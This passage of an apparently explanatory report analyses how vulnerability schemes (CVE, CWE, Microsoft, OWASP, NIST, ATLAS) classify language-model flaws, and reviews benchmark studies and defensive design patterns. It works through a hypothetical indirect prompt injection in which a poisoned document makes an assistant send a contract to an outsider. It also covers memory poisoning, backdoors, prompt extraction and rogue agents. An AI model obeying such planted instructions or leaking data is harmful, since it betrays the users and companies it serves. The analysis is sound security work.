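The missing approval step is a default setting that directly enables exploitation, which points towards a vulnerability. The answer would change if the assistant normally asked for approval and the customer's administrator had switched that off despite a clear warning, because CNAs should not treat well-documented changes by an authorised user as vulnerabilities in the product. If the assistant also had a filter for hostile pages that failed to catch this one, the failure would not count as a separate vulnerability, nor would it be a reason to disregard the leak.

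Next the CNA has to decide how many vulnerabilities to count. The leak needs both a model that follows instructions on the page and a tool that sends the file. CNAs should treat conditions that depend on each other like this as one vulnerability, and the record may list more than one cause, so they don't have to settle which cause is more fundamental. If the assistant could also leak the contract through an image link, repairing the web tool would leave that route open. The supplier could therefore fix the two flaws independently, and each should get its own identifier. This supports Thacker's complaint about companies that close such reports as duplicates. A CNA that isn't sure whether two flaws can be fixed independently should assign one identifier.

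The supplier might answer that the fault lies in the rented model. Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, the CNA must assign a separate identifier to each product that uses it insecurely. If it can't, the CNA must assign a single identifier that covers all the products. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers.

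The CVE Program probably wrote the rule with protocols and libraries in mind, but it fits models well. The supplier could have required approval before anything left the customer's network, or limited the tool to trusted addresses. Either would have made this use of the model much safer, so the identifier seems to belong to the assistant. Someone might argue for a single identifier if they think no assistant can safely combine a model, private files and strangers' web pages, though a developer could still use the model securely by leaving out the files or the web pages.

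The rules exclude the two remaining reasons to refuse. The CNA can't decline just because the product contains a model, and it shouldn't decline because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. The assistant's flaw should therefore get an identifier, provided that somebody makes it public. But a supplier that repairs a hosted assistant overnight may prefer not to disclose the flaw. The rules only recommend that CNAs disclose flaws that could cause significant harm or that require action from others, so the customer might never see a record of the flaw that exposed its contract.

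### NVIDIA's argument against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads. According to NVIDIA, a CVE proposed for a model describes either a flaw in the software around the model, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical behaviour that comes with machine learning, such as memorising training data. NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection attack, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application around it.

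NVIDIA has an interest in limiting CVE identifiers to the software around models, because it publishes models and would have fewer entries to handle. But it also makes some of that software and would still have to handle those entries. Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, that bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program that runs models for other applications, have received ordinary CVE identifiers.

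NVIDIA proposes two test questions. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function of inference in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to this model, so that a CVE identifier would help users find and fix it. If the issue is not unique, an entry would only restate a type of attack that works on all models. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case.

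NVIDIA then applies this reasoning to the main types of attack. If someone copies a model by querying it many times, NVIDIA blames the service that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail. If a model reproduces private records from its training data, NVIDIA considers this expected behavior and says developers should add system-level protections. It treats jailbreaks as a failure of the application to detect or limit hostile queries. Its most convincing example is malicious code that runs when a program opens a model file. The loading software or the file format is at fault, and converting the file to a safe format removes the risk.

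NVIDIA allows one exception, for models whose training data an attacker has poisoned so that they misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears in their input. The poisoned weights are a particular file that users can identify and stop using, so a CVE may be worthwhile, although NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models come from is often a better answer. This exception agrees with the CVE rule on maliciously modified products, which mentions backdoors.

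But the exception fits poorly with the first test question. NVIDIA does not count a model as vulnerable when an adversarial input fools it, on the grounds that the model "applies its parameters as trained", but a backdoored model does that too. The backdoor differs in that someone planted it in a file that others can identify, which is relevant to the second question. The exception also implies that a file of numbers can be the right thing to assign a CVE identifier to.

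The CVE rules give further reasons to doubt the first question. They say CNAs should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, so a product can work exactly as its makers intended and still be vulnerable. One of the CVE Program's examples of changed circumstances, CVE-2004-2761, concerns MD5, an algorithm for computing short fingerprints of data. MD5 still does what its designer specified, but it received an identifier because attackers can produce two different files with the same fingerprint. That weakness is in the algorithm itself, wherever people use it, so the second question would probably have excluded it too. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition also omits the second half, which covers violations of security policy and doesn't require a malfunction.

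A CNA would break rule 4.2.3 if it refused every report about a model simply because a model was involved. But NVIDIA bases its advice on how attacks work, and its exception means it would accept some reports. A CNA could follow this advice without breaking the rule by examining each report, though a busy one could easily turn it into a blanket refusal.

Rule 4.2.7 is a bigger problem for NVIDIA's view that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", because CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available. CNAs should also assign identifiers to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, which counts against reading the rule as covering only flaws whose fix hasn't arrived yet. Fixability helps a CNA decide how many vulnerabilities there are, but has little to do with whether there is one.

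NVIDIA's practical point holds despite these objections. A CVE record lists products as affected, unaffected or unknown, with no way to mark one as affected 19% of the time. Models differ in how often they follow hostile text, so a customer would learn very little from an entry that marked them all as affected. An entry for the document assistant could identify which tool to switch off. This is a good reason to assign most identifiers to applications, and rule 4.2.14 has much the same result. It is a weaker reason never to assign them to models, because one model might have a severe flaw that its next version lacks.

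### The spam filter that outsiders could copy

A CVE record from March 2020 already involved a learned model. The record, *CVE-2019-20634*, concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which scores incoming mail to catch spam and malicious messages. The product wrote its scores into email headers. An outsider who collected enough of these scores could build a copy of the scoring model, study it, and then write malicious emails that would get good scores from the original.

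NVIDIA would call this model extraction, and its diagnosis fits because the application exposed detailed output and the record attributes the flaw to the email product. Proofpoint could have blocked this method by leaving the scores out of the headers, without changing the model. The identifier was useful here, although NVIDIA argues that identifiers for this kind of attack add nothing because anyone with unrestricted access to a model can attempt it. Customers learned which product was affected and up to what date from the record, which also links to the supplier's own advisory.

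The flaw did not fit easily into the usual form of a CVE record. MITRE, which assigned the identifier, left the type of weakness blank. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the type as "Incorrect Comparison", although nothing in the description involves a faulty comparison. The severity score of 3.7 out of 10 counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it reflects the leak of information about the model but not the malicious emails that might get through.

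The current rules roughly support that division. Writing an email that gets past an imperfect filter is not normally a vulnerability. Exposing scores that let outsiders reconstruct the filter could still count as a flaw in how Proofpoint implemented it. A CNA could probably assign the same identifier today, but only on the basis of the exposed scores.

### What the CVE AI Working Group has concluded

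The CVE Program has been trying to settle its position on AI since at least 2023. In the minutes of a Board meeting that July, the CVE Program (2023) said it needed to tell CNAs which AI flaws fall within its purview, and gave the example that "a model training issue is not a vulnerability". Without a definition of "training issue", this example is hard to reconcile with the rule on backdoored products, since an attacker can plant a backdoor through training. The minutes also mention a recent email exchange on the subject between a Board member and NVIDIA.

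Board members sorted examples of supposed AI vulnerabilities at a workshop in spring 2024, and a working group grew out of the meetings that followed. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) from August list four topics on its agenda. The group considered the first one straightforward, because a vulnerability in an AI tool is like one in any other tool. The other three were open:

- whether poor output is a vulnerability
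- whether it is a vulnerability when a model trained on, say, medical conditions gives poor results in a business
- how to record the affected versions of a service that may change more than once a day

The rule on security impact seems to resolve the first two of these. A bad answer that gives attackers no advantage and breaks no security policy isn't a vulnerability, whatever the model was trained on. The problem of versions is harder, because the affected service may have changed by the time a CNA publishes a record.

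Progress after that was slow. By December 2024 the group had grown to 30 members and was preparing a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI (CVE Program, 2024). In January 2025 it was drafting a document that would guide CNAs once its members reached consensus.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) report that by October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. The draft covers prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The group's main conclusion was that the flaws are usually in the software built around a model rather than in the model itself. This is close to NVIDIA's position, though given the earlier emails, the two may not have reached it independently. The Board also discussed the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits.

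Keller gives a more specific, though second-hand, account of the group's early thinking. He reports that the group separated two kinds of prompt injection. One kind is essentially a way past a detector and generally shouldn't receive an identifier. The other produces a familiar security weakness, such as exposing personal data, and can receive one. The document assistant's leak would be of the second kind.

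The CVE Program has since turned its attention to the use of AI to find bugs. More than 700 people registered for its July 2026 forum on the flood of reports from AI tools, and the CVE Program (2026) recorded no clear consensus on how far the programme should change. It has also made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNAs, but under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, such companies assign identifiers as researchers and may not do so for products whose suppliers are already CNAs. The rules that took effect in August 2026 mention AI only to forbid decisions based on the type of technology alone, so each CNA must still use its own judgement about prompt injection.

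## What the main security taxonomies classify

A CVE record must give the type or cause of a flaw, so a CNA that assigns an identifier to an assistant that leaks data must also decide what kind of mistake its developers made. Several organisations publish classification schemes, but these give different answers. Some of the differences reflect disagreement about language models, but many arise because the schemes classify different things. CWE sorts weaknesses, Microsoft's classification grades reported flaws, OWASP ranks risks, NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks, and MITRE's ATLAS sorts the methods that attackers use.

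One hypothetical case can be checked against each taxonomy. A company's assistant answers questions from a store of documents and can send requests to any web address without approval. An outsider submits a document containing hidden instructions, and the company adds it to the store. Weeks later, an employee asks a question, and the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions, and sends a confidential contract to the outsider's server.

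### Weaknesses in how a product builds its prompts

The obvious CWE entry for this case is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE added it that November as a subtype of CWE-77, command injection. CVE Numbering Authorities may use it to classify real vulnerabilities.

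Under the definition, the fault lies in how the product constructs the prompt, which is roughly where Thacker and NVIDIA would place it. But MITRE also lists training that didn't account for malicious input as one way to introduce the weakness, so the model's maker can be at fault too. MITRE includes "prompt injection" only as an alternate term, which it calls "attack-oriented" and applies to any tampering with a prompt, whether through this weakness or another.

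MITRE also warns analysts to use CWE-1427 only if the flaw involves improper neutralisation while the product generates the prompt. It names three concerns for which "the root cause might be a different weakness": sensitive information that ended up in a prompt by accident, jailbreaking, and prompts built from third-party sources that the product shouldn't have trusted, as in indirect prompt injection. Although CWE-1427 lists "prompt injection" as an alternate name, it may therefore be the wrong entry for indirect prompt injection, which can let strangers steal data.

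This warning is hard to apply to the poisoned document. The assistant's job includes reading what outsiders submit, so the company was right to let it read the document. The company should not have trusted the document as a source of instructions, but the product did not distinguish between these two uses. Elsewhere in the entry, MITRE tells developers to treat anything untrusted that they retrieve as potentially malicious, which suggests that the case belongs under CWE-1427, though an analyst could also defend excluding it.

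Neutralisation works well for some products and badly for others, as two examples in version 4.19.1 of the entry show. (MITRE revised the examples in October 2026.) In the first, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and a user adds another request after the second number. The fix is to accept only the letters CWE, a hyphen and digits. This is nearly as reliable as a parameterised query, because nobody can write an instruction in that format. In the second, a developer puts a secret token in the system prompt and a user asks for it. The first suggested fix is another paragraph telling the model to refuse. MITRE considers this a significant improvement but says only testing and monitoring could confirm it, and suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt.

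A contract is more like the second example, since no filter can reduce it to digits. MITRE nevertheless rates sanitising users' input as a highly effective mitigation, which seems wrong for any product that must accept free text.

### Weaknesses in what a product does with the output

MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that call a generative model, whose behaviour nobody can directly control, and don't check well enough that its output fits the intended security, content or privacy policy. Members of a CWE working group on AI wrote the entry in June and July 2024, and decided to publish it quickly and improve it later. MITRE discourages CNAs from assigning it to real vulnerabilities because it may change and people often misinterpret it.

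The notes on this entry describe prompt injection as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses" and direct analysts to more familiar causes. If a program runs the model's output as code, analysts should consider CWE-94, code injection. If the program should have encoded the output before passing it on, they should consider CWE-116. For most other cases of prompt injection, MITRE recommends CWE-77. This advice dates from July 2024, before CWE-1427 existed, when MITRE had just added an example of prompt injection to CWE-77.

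MITRE compares many of these bugs to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker's text sits in a database until another part of the program puts it into a query. With prompt injection, the text passes through a model instead, and the flaw is in whichever component fails to handle the model's output safely. This comparison works well when the output is code or part of a web page, but less well for the poisoned document, because the web tool receives a valid request containing nothing to neutralise. In that case, the product doesn't check whether anybody authorised the request, which is closer to CWE-862, missing authorization.

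CNAs have used CWE-1426 despite the advice. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists an April 2025 vulnerability in Mattermost, a workplace chat program, that closely resembles the poisoned document case. Mattermost hadn't restricted which domains its AI plugin could contact, so a logged-in attacker could use prompt injection to extract data from servers that the victim could reach.

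CNAs don't have to choose a single entry. In November 2026 Amazon filed a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted development environment, under both CWE-1427 and the entry for operating-system command injection, according to *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. Hostile content could run commands in a customer's environment if the agent repeated it back to the user. According to the record, this happened with particular models, and it lists five. Some filings are mistakes. IBM filed an ordinary library-loading bug in its IBM i operating system under CWE-1427, probably a typo for CWE-427, which covers that kind of flaw.

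### Whether AI needs its own list of weaknesses

In April 2026, version 4.20 of CWE grouped the relevant entries in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. The collection has 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses, and MITRE wrote no new ones for it. Four are specific to AI: CWE-1426, CWE-1427, CWE-1039 (recognition systems that altered images or sounds can fool) and CWE-1434 (model settings that produce too many errors).

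The other 13 entries are familiar problems such as path traversal, code injection and missing authorization. They include CWE-250, running with more privileges than a task needs, for which MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name. Memory poisoning has no entry in the collection, but CWE-501, an older entry outside it, fits rather well. It covers products that mix trusted and untrusted data in one structure, as an assistant does when it saves a stranger's sentence among the user's preferences.

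The argument for a separate AI list is that the general entries were written for languages with a formal grammar. CWE-77 is about neutralising "special elements" in a command, and English has no special elements. Analysts who apply it to a hostile paragraph stretch it to mean little more than "the attacker's words had an effect". A separate list could describe learned behaviour directly, including failures such as memory poisoning that the general entries describe only loosely.

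MITRE has two replies. The first is that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses that occur in most kinds of software, and a developer who consulted only an AI list might miss them. The second is that CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whereas AI specialists emphasise the difference between control and data. MITRE counts "data-driven behaviors such as AI/ML" as a possible source of insecure behaviour, alongside design, code and configuration. If that is right, a learned model can have a weakness without a faulty line of code. MITRE is therefore more willing than NVIDIA to classify model flaws as weaknesses.

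It doesn't settle which behaviour is insecure, though. MITRE concedes that, as of version 4.20, it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. Its own sorting reflects the difficulty. *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* tells analysts to ask whether a weakness is unique to AI or just happens to appear in AI software, but it also lists three of the four AI-specific entries.

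Version 5.0 followed on 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it added 16 weaknesses, bringing the total to 956, and changed the structure of entries, which can now state the phase of an AI system's development in which a weakness arises and record overlaps with other entries. Both changes would be useful for prompt injection, where CWE-77, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 partly overlap. CWE-1427 now has a label for the training phase, but the copy at CIRCL shows that its definition and the warning about indirect injection are unchanged. MITRE also revised the research and maintenance notes for CWE-1426.

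MITRE seems to be moving away from a separate list. In September 2026 it announced a group to replace its domain-specific efforts and to improve how CWE defines weaknesses across software, hardware and AI. That is probably the right choice while so few known weaknesses are unique to AI, provided somebody fills gaps like the one for memory.

### Microsoft's tests for a reportable flaw

Microsoft grades the reports it receives against what it calls a bug bar. In 2023 Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added three categories to it:

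- **Inference manipulation** changes a model's response to an individual request but leaves the model itself alone.
- **Model manipulation** is tampering during training, either with the data or with the training code, architecture or settings.
- **Inferential information disclosure** lets an attacker work out something they can't read directly, such as whether one person's record was in the training data, or what the system prompt says.

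These categories supplement the older ones. If a thief copies a model's parameters from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats that as ordinary information disclosure, because the thief did not have to infer the parameters.

Prompt injection belongs to the first category, under the name "command injection". Microsoft counts it as a vulnerability only if the injected text can "substantially change the behavior of the model", for example by making it perform a completely different task. Adding irrelevant information doesn't qualify. Without this threshold, any assistant that takes in strangers' text, as an email assistant does all day, would count as vulnerable even when it worked as advertised. Miessler's argument from the Pope has no such threshold. Microsoft's term is broader than prompt injection in one respect, because it also covers commands that arrive in a specially made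 image.

The threshold is hard to apply to attacks that contain no command. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example, an email falsely states that the department head has approved a refund. An assistant that pays the refund is doing its normal task using false information, which is hardly command injection. Microsoft has another type, input perturbation, for altered inputs that consistently produce wrong outputs and have a demonstrable security impact, mainly in systems that make decisions. The false email might qualify, but Microsoft meant this type for adversarial examples, such as an image with slightly altered pixels, and a lie isn't really an altered version of a valid input.

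Microsoft also considers who is affected. If only the attacker sees the manipulated response, the flaw is out of scope, and the finder should report it to the product team like any other non-security bug. For example, a user who gets a chatbot to write something rude that only they see has not crossed a boundary between people, because the attacker and the supposed victim are the same person. Severity rises when other users see the response or when it affects decisions about them.

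That reasoning doesn't cover every case, because the supplier can be a victim even when only the attacker sees the output. In a November 2026 record that CIRCL reproduces, a logged-in user could make the chat assistant in OpsTree's REMS product reveal its system prompt. Only the attacker saw the response, but the prompt belonged to someone else. Microsoft has a separate type for this in the third category, prompt extraction, and grades it by how sensitive the prompt is. The test is therefore whether anyone other than the attacker loses something, and who sees the response is a rough guide to that.

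Microsoft's 2023 classification has no separate category for excessive permissions. They still affect severity, which depends on what the product does with a manipulated response, so a tool that sends files raises the rating. Memory poisoning fits better under command injection than under model manipulation, which is limited to training, because a saved memory influences later requests without changing the model's parameters. The classification doesn't discuss memory, but Microsoft promised to add vulnerability types as new ones emerged.

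### OWASP's two lists of risks

OWASP publishes one top-ten list for applications that use language models and another for agents. In August 2026 OWASP (2026) described the new edition of the first as a guide to "the most critical security risks" facing such applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
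3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The entries are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is an attack, sensitive information disclosure is a harm that might result from it, and improper output handling is a developer's mistake. Misinformation can occur without an attacker. Mixing these kinds is fine for a list of concerns, but it means that one incident can fall under several entries.

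Excessive agency is the entry closest to an ordinary software flaw. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the sixth entry in OWASP's previous edition, defined it as "the vulnerability that enables damaging actions" when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the reason. OWASP therefore called an item on a list of risks a "vulnerability", while MITRE now treats "excessive agency" as the name of a weakness. MITRE's usage fits the CVE definition better because excessive agency is a type of flaw.

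The ranking also needs to be read with care because it rests mainly on a community vote, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains. For this edition, OWASP also analysed incident data for the first time, covering 7,714 incidents, and found that the data differed from the vote in specific, useful places. Checking the vote against incidents is an improvement, though incident data is biased towards harms that somebody notices and reports.

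The list for agents came out in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also describes the list's entries as security risks. Prompt injection mostly comes under "agent goal hijack", which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes as an attacker manipulating an agent's input to change its goals. No single entry covers excessive permissions, but the entries for tool misuse and for identity and privilege abuse both come close.

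Memory poisoning shares an entry with the poisoning of document stores and of a model's working context. Palo Alto Networks describes attackers who plant false knowledge or hidden triggers there that affect later sessions or other agents. OWASP (2025) emphasises that the behaviour changes long after the original interaction. This delay matters for investigation as well as for classification, because the attacker's message may be weeks old by the time the harm occurs.

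The tenth entry, "rogue agents", covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. An agent could do serious damage in these ways without anyone exploiting anything. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definition of a vulnerability could include the underlying weakness, because it covers weaknesses that someone can trigger by accident. A rogue agent fits the CVE definition poorly unless an outsider can provoke it.

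### Attacks and the methods of attackers

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle in which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates direct prompting attacks from indirect prompt injection. Because this distinction depends on the attacker's position and requires no theory of the root cause, it helps with the question that CWE-1427 handles badly.

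Excessive permissions have no category of their own in such a scheme because they aren't a class of attack, even though they determine what an attack can achieve. Memory poisoning is also hard to classify, because machine learning researchers have traditionally used "poisoning" for tampering with training data, and a hostile memory changes no parameters. It has more in common with indirect prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the word "poisoning" inadequate on its own, because an attacker might poison training data, a document store, a tool's description or a memory, and these need different defences.

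ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way to achieve it. Prompt injection is a technique with direct and indirect forms. Poisoning an agent's context, including its memory, is another. The unofficial site *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* lists a technique called *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which describes the last step of the invented leak almost exactly. Excessive permissions are again not listed as a technique, because they are a condition that an attacker finds and exploits.

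Any catalogue of attackers' methods should include phishing, but no one would assign it a CVE identifier. A company can face a phishing attempt without having a vulnerable product, and the same is true of prompt injection, which ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy both list. Defenders can use these taxonomies to decide what to test and watch for, but not to establish that a particular product is flawed.

The links between attacks and weaknesses are incomplete. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, the page for CWE-1426 in an experimental catalogue of defences, lists no related attack techniques or defences.

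### The poisoned document in every scheme

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the leak belongs |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | Weaknesses | CWE-862 for the missing authorization check, or CWE-250 if the assistant never needed the web tool. CWE-1427 is arguable, and CWE-1426 fits but MITRE discourages it |
| Microsoft's severity classification | Reported flaws, by type and severity | Inference manipulation (command injection), with a higher severity because someone other than the attacker suffers |
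| OWASP's list for language-model applications | Risks | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency |
| OWASP's list for agents | Risks | Agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and memory and context poisoning |
| NIST's taxonomy | Attacks | Indirect prompt injection by an attacker who wants private data |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration through an agent's tool |

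Most of these answers are compatible. The outsider used indirect prompt injection, the company suffered a disclosure, and the developer left out an authorization check. Only the CWE row is in real dispute, and it matters most to whoever has to repair the product. A developer would have trouble disputing CWE-862 here, since an approval step would have stopped the contract from leaving even if the model had followed every injected instruction.

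The schemes lead to different verdicts on a milder version of the case, because they differ on how much harm a vulnerability requires. Suppose the hidden instructions only make the assistant ignore the employee's question and praise the outsider's company. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy would still describe this as indirect prompt injection. Microsoft could accept it as a vulnerability, since the behaviour changed substantially and another user saw the result. A CNA would probably find no security impact and assign no CVE ID.

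### Reading a list of risks as a list of vulnerabilities

Companies often check products against OWASP's lists and might then report that an assistant "has" the first and third vulnerabilities. Such a finding doesn't identify a specific flaw in the product. Prompt injection in general has no affected versions and no single cause for a developer to look for, so the supplier can't say when the problem is fixed.

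It also distorts the count. The poisoned document falls under three entries on each of OWASP's two lists, so a careless auditor could report six findings. Under the CVE rules it would probably be one vulnerability. An auditor could just as easily make the opposite error, which Thacker complains about, and report several separate flaws as the single finding "prompt injection".

Risk lists also leave out each system's security policy. An assistant that answers customers needs permission to email outsiders, but for one that summarises contracts the same permission is excessive. A risk list can only flag the general risk that permissions might be too broad. Nobody can tell whether an attacker broke a rule until someone specifies what the particular assistant may do, and for whom.

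A product can also pass such a check and still be insecure. OWASP's ten entries for language-model applications don't single out path traversal or unsafe file loading, both of which are in MITRE's collection of weaknesses common in AI products. An auditor might fit them under a broader entry such as supply chain risks, but would first have to know to look for them.

The risk lists are still useful to a designer, who has no finished product to find vulnerabilities in. Excessive agency, for example, is worth reducing before anyone demonstrates an attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest keeping the different kinds of information apart by recording an attack's stage, objective, mechanism, required capability and possible defences in separate fields. They define a vulnerability as a weakness, but their table of typical vulnerabilities includes jailbreaks and direct injection, which are attacks,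 alongside excessive privileges.

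## What controlled experiments measure

The taxonomies can classify a poisoned document, but researchers need experiments to find out how often one would get a contract out of the company. They give an agent a fixed task, such as answering a question from a store of documents, and place hostile instructions in something it will process. The attack success rate is the share of runs that lead to a harmful result the researchers defined in advance. Most researchers also run the tasks without an attack, because an agent that refused every request would otherwise look perfectly secure.

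AgentDojo, a benchmark that several research groups use, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals for an attacker, using simulated tools for office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for teams of agents and combined the tasks and goals into 949 attacks on each model.

The check for the harmful result is easy to get wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. The user's own task often needed the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attacker and ran the right database query still counted as compromised. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by looking at what the agent had done with the tool, such as which address it had emailed. The success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (3 runs).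 The benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 hostile texts, but counted each of them as an attack. One open model with a reported rate of 62.8% scored zero when Shaw tested it again, although it had processed the hostile text in 41 of the 43 attacks.

Smaller differences in scoring also matter, because two published attack success rates are hard to compare unless both teams counted the same thing. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), the average success rate was 19.6% with a language model as judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

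### A formal definition for the model

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) say in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that people use "vulnerability" loosely when they discuss language models. Under their formal definition, an agent has an "LLM vulnerability" when an attacker who controls part of its model's input text can manipulate the model's output or change what the agent does next. Let *C* be everything the model *m* receives at one step, and *C′* the same text with an attack inserted. The attacker exploits the vulnerability when *m*(*C′*) ≠ *m*(*C*), meaning that the output differs from what it would have been without the attack.

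They describe such vulnerabilities as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because following instructions in ordinary language makes models both useful and open to attack. Their view is close to David C's, though they still apply the word "vulnerability" to the model, while Thacker would reserve it for the software around the model.

A model keeps nothing between calls, so each call contains everything the model needs for the next step. This let the researchers test one step without building the whole agent. They wrote ten such test cases, each for a different application, at three levels of protection. The first level has a short system prompt with few security rules. The second has a longer prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless text around the attack. The third returns to the short prompt but adds a second call in which the same model judges whether something is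 wrong.

The attacks came from an online game in which 947 people tried to break the ten applications. Players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues retried the successful ones on seven models and kept the 210 that worked best. They then tested 34 models, running each attack five times at every level of its application, for 3,150 scored attempts per model. A model's score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely its output matched what the attacker wanted, on average, so a lower score is better.

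Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked as the most secure. Most models did better when they could reason before answering, except for some very small ones. With reasoning off, larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. The ranking is now about a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

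A model's score depends heavily on the quality of the attacks used to test it. The 210 selected attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the weaker ones that Bazinska and colleagues released publicly. They chose the 210 attacks for their success against seven models, so newer models may look slightly better than they should, but the ranking stayed stable when the researchers varied the selection.

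### Which changes of output count

Taken literally, the definition covers too much. A model's output is partly random, so *m*(*C′*) can differ from *m*(*C*) even if the attack had no effect. An easy fix is to ask whether the attack changes the *probability* of each output. But an honest client's email also changes these probabilities, as it should if the assistant is to summarise it. The definition excludes the client only because it uses the word "attacker", and deciding who is an attacker requires a security policy, which is a rule about what a sender may cause.

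The experiment's scoring is stricter than the definition. Each test case specifies the attacker's objective, such as getting a coding assistant to add a malicious package, and an output scores highly only if it comes close to that objective. Random variation and irrelevant changes usually don't produce high scores.

An attacker can reach an objective without breaking any rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses a travel task in AgentDojo where an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word. The benchmark recorded a successful attack because the quotation contained the string it was searching for. The output had changed and matched the attacker's goal, but quoting the reviews to a user who wants to know what they say is not a breach.

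In another AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. If the file asks for a payment to the attacker, the agent can make it while doing exactly what the user said. CaMeL's designers, whose defence has been tested on this benchmark, exclude this case from the attacks they try to stop. Probably no sensible user means to give a file's author control of their bank account, but that is a claim about the user's implicit policy, and comparing outputs can't establish it.

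A change of output shows that a model is susceptible, which is useful to know when choosing one. A vulnerability in the CVE sense also requires that a security policy be broken. Microsoft's requirement that an attack "substantially change" the model's behaviour is stricter than requiring any change of output, but it doesn't test whether a policy was broken. Altering a single digit in an account number can be disastrous, while a much larger change can be harmless.

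### Separating instructions from data outside the model

Other researchers leave the model as it is and change the software around it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six designs that each restrict what the agent can do.

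| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | If it comes from the user, cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it processes any outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
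| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and has tools; another processes untrusted text and has none | Supply a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the content that the program handles |
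| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence whatever the model did before the removal |

These patterns come from a design argument, and the table of remaining attacks shows that none of them makes hostile text harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also match the patterns to ten applications. An email and calendar assistant could use three of the patterns, but they suggest only the dual-model pattern for a software engineering agent, which has to read many kinds of outside code and documentation.

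CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known example of the fifth pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on a dual-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of a worker who asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss.

1. A planning model receives the worker's request and descriptions of the tools, but no calendar entries. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the text formatted, and emails the result to the boss.
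2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, with no access to tools, formats the calendar text. The interpreter stores its output in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
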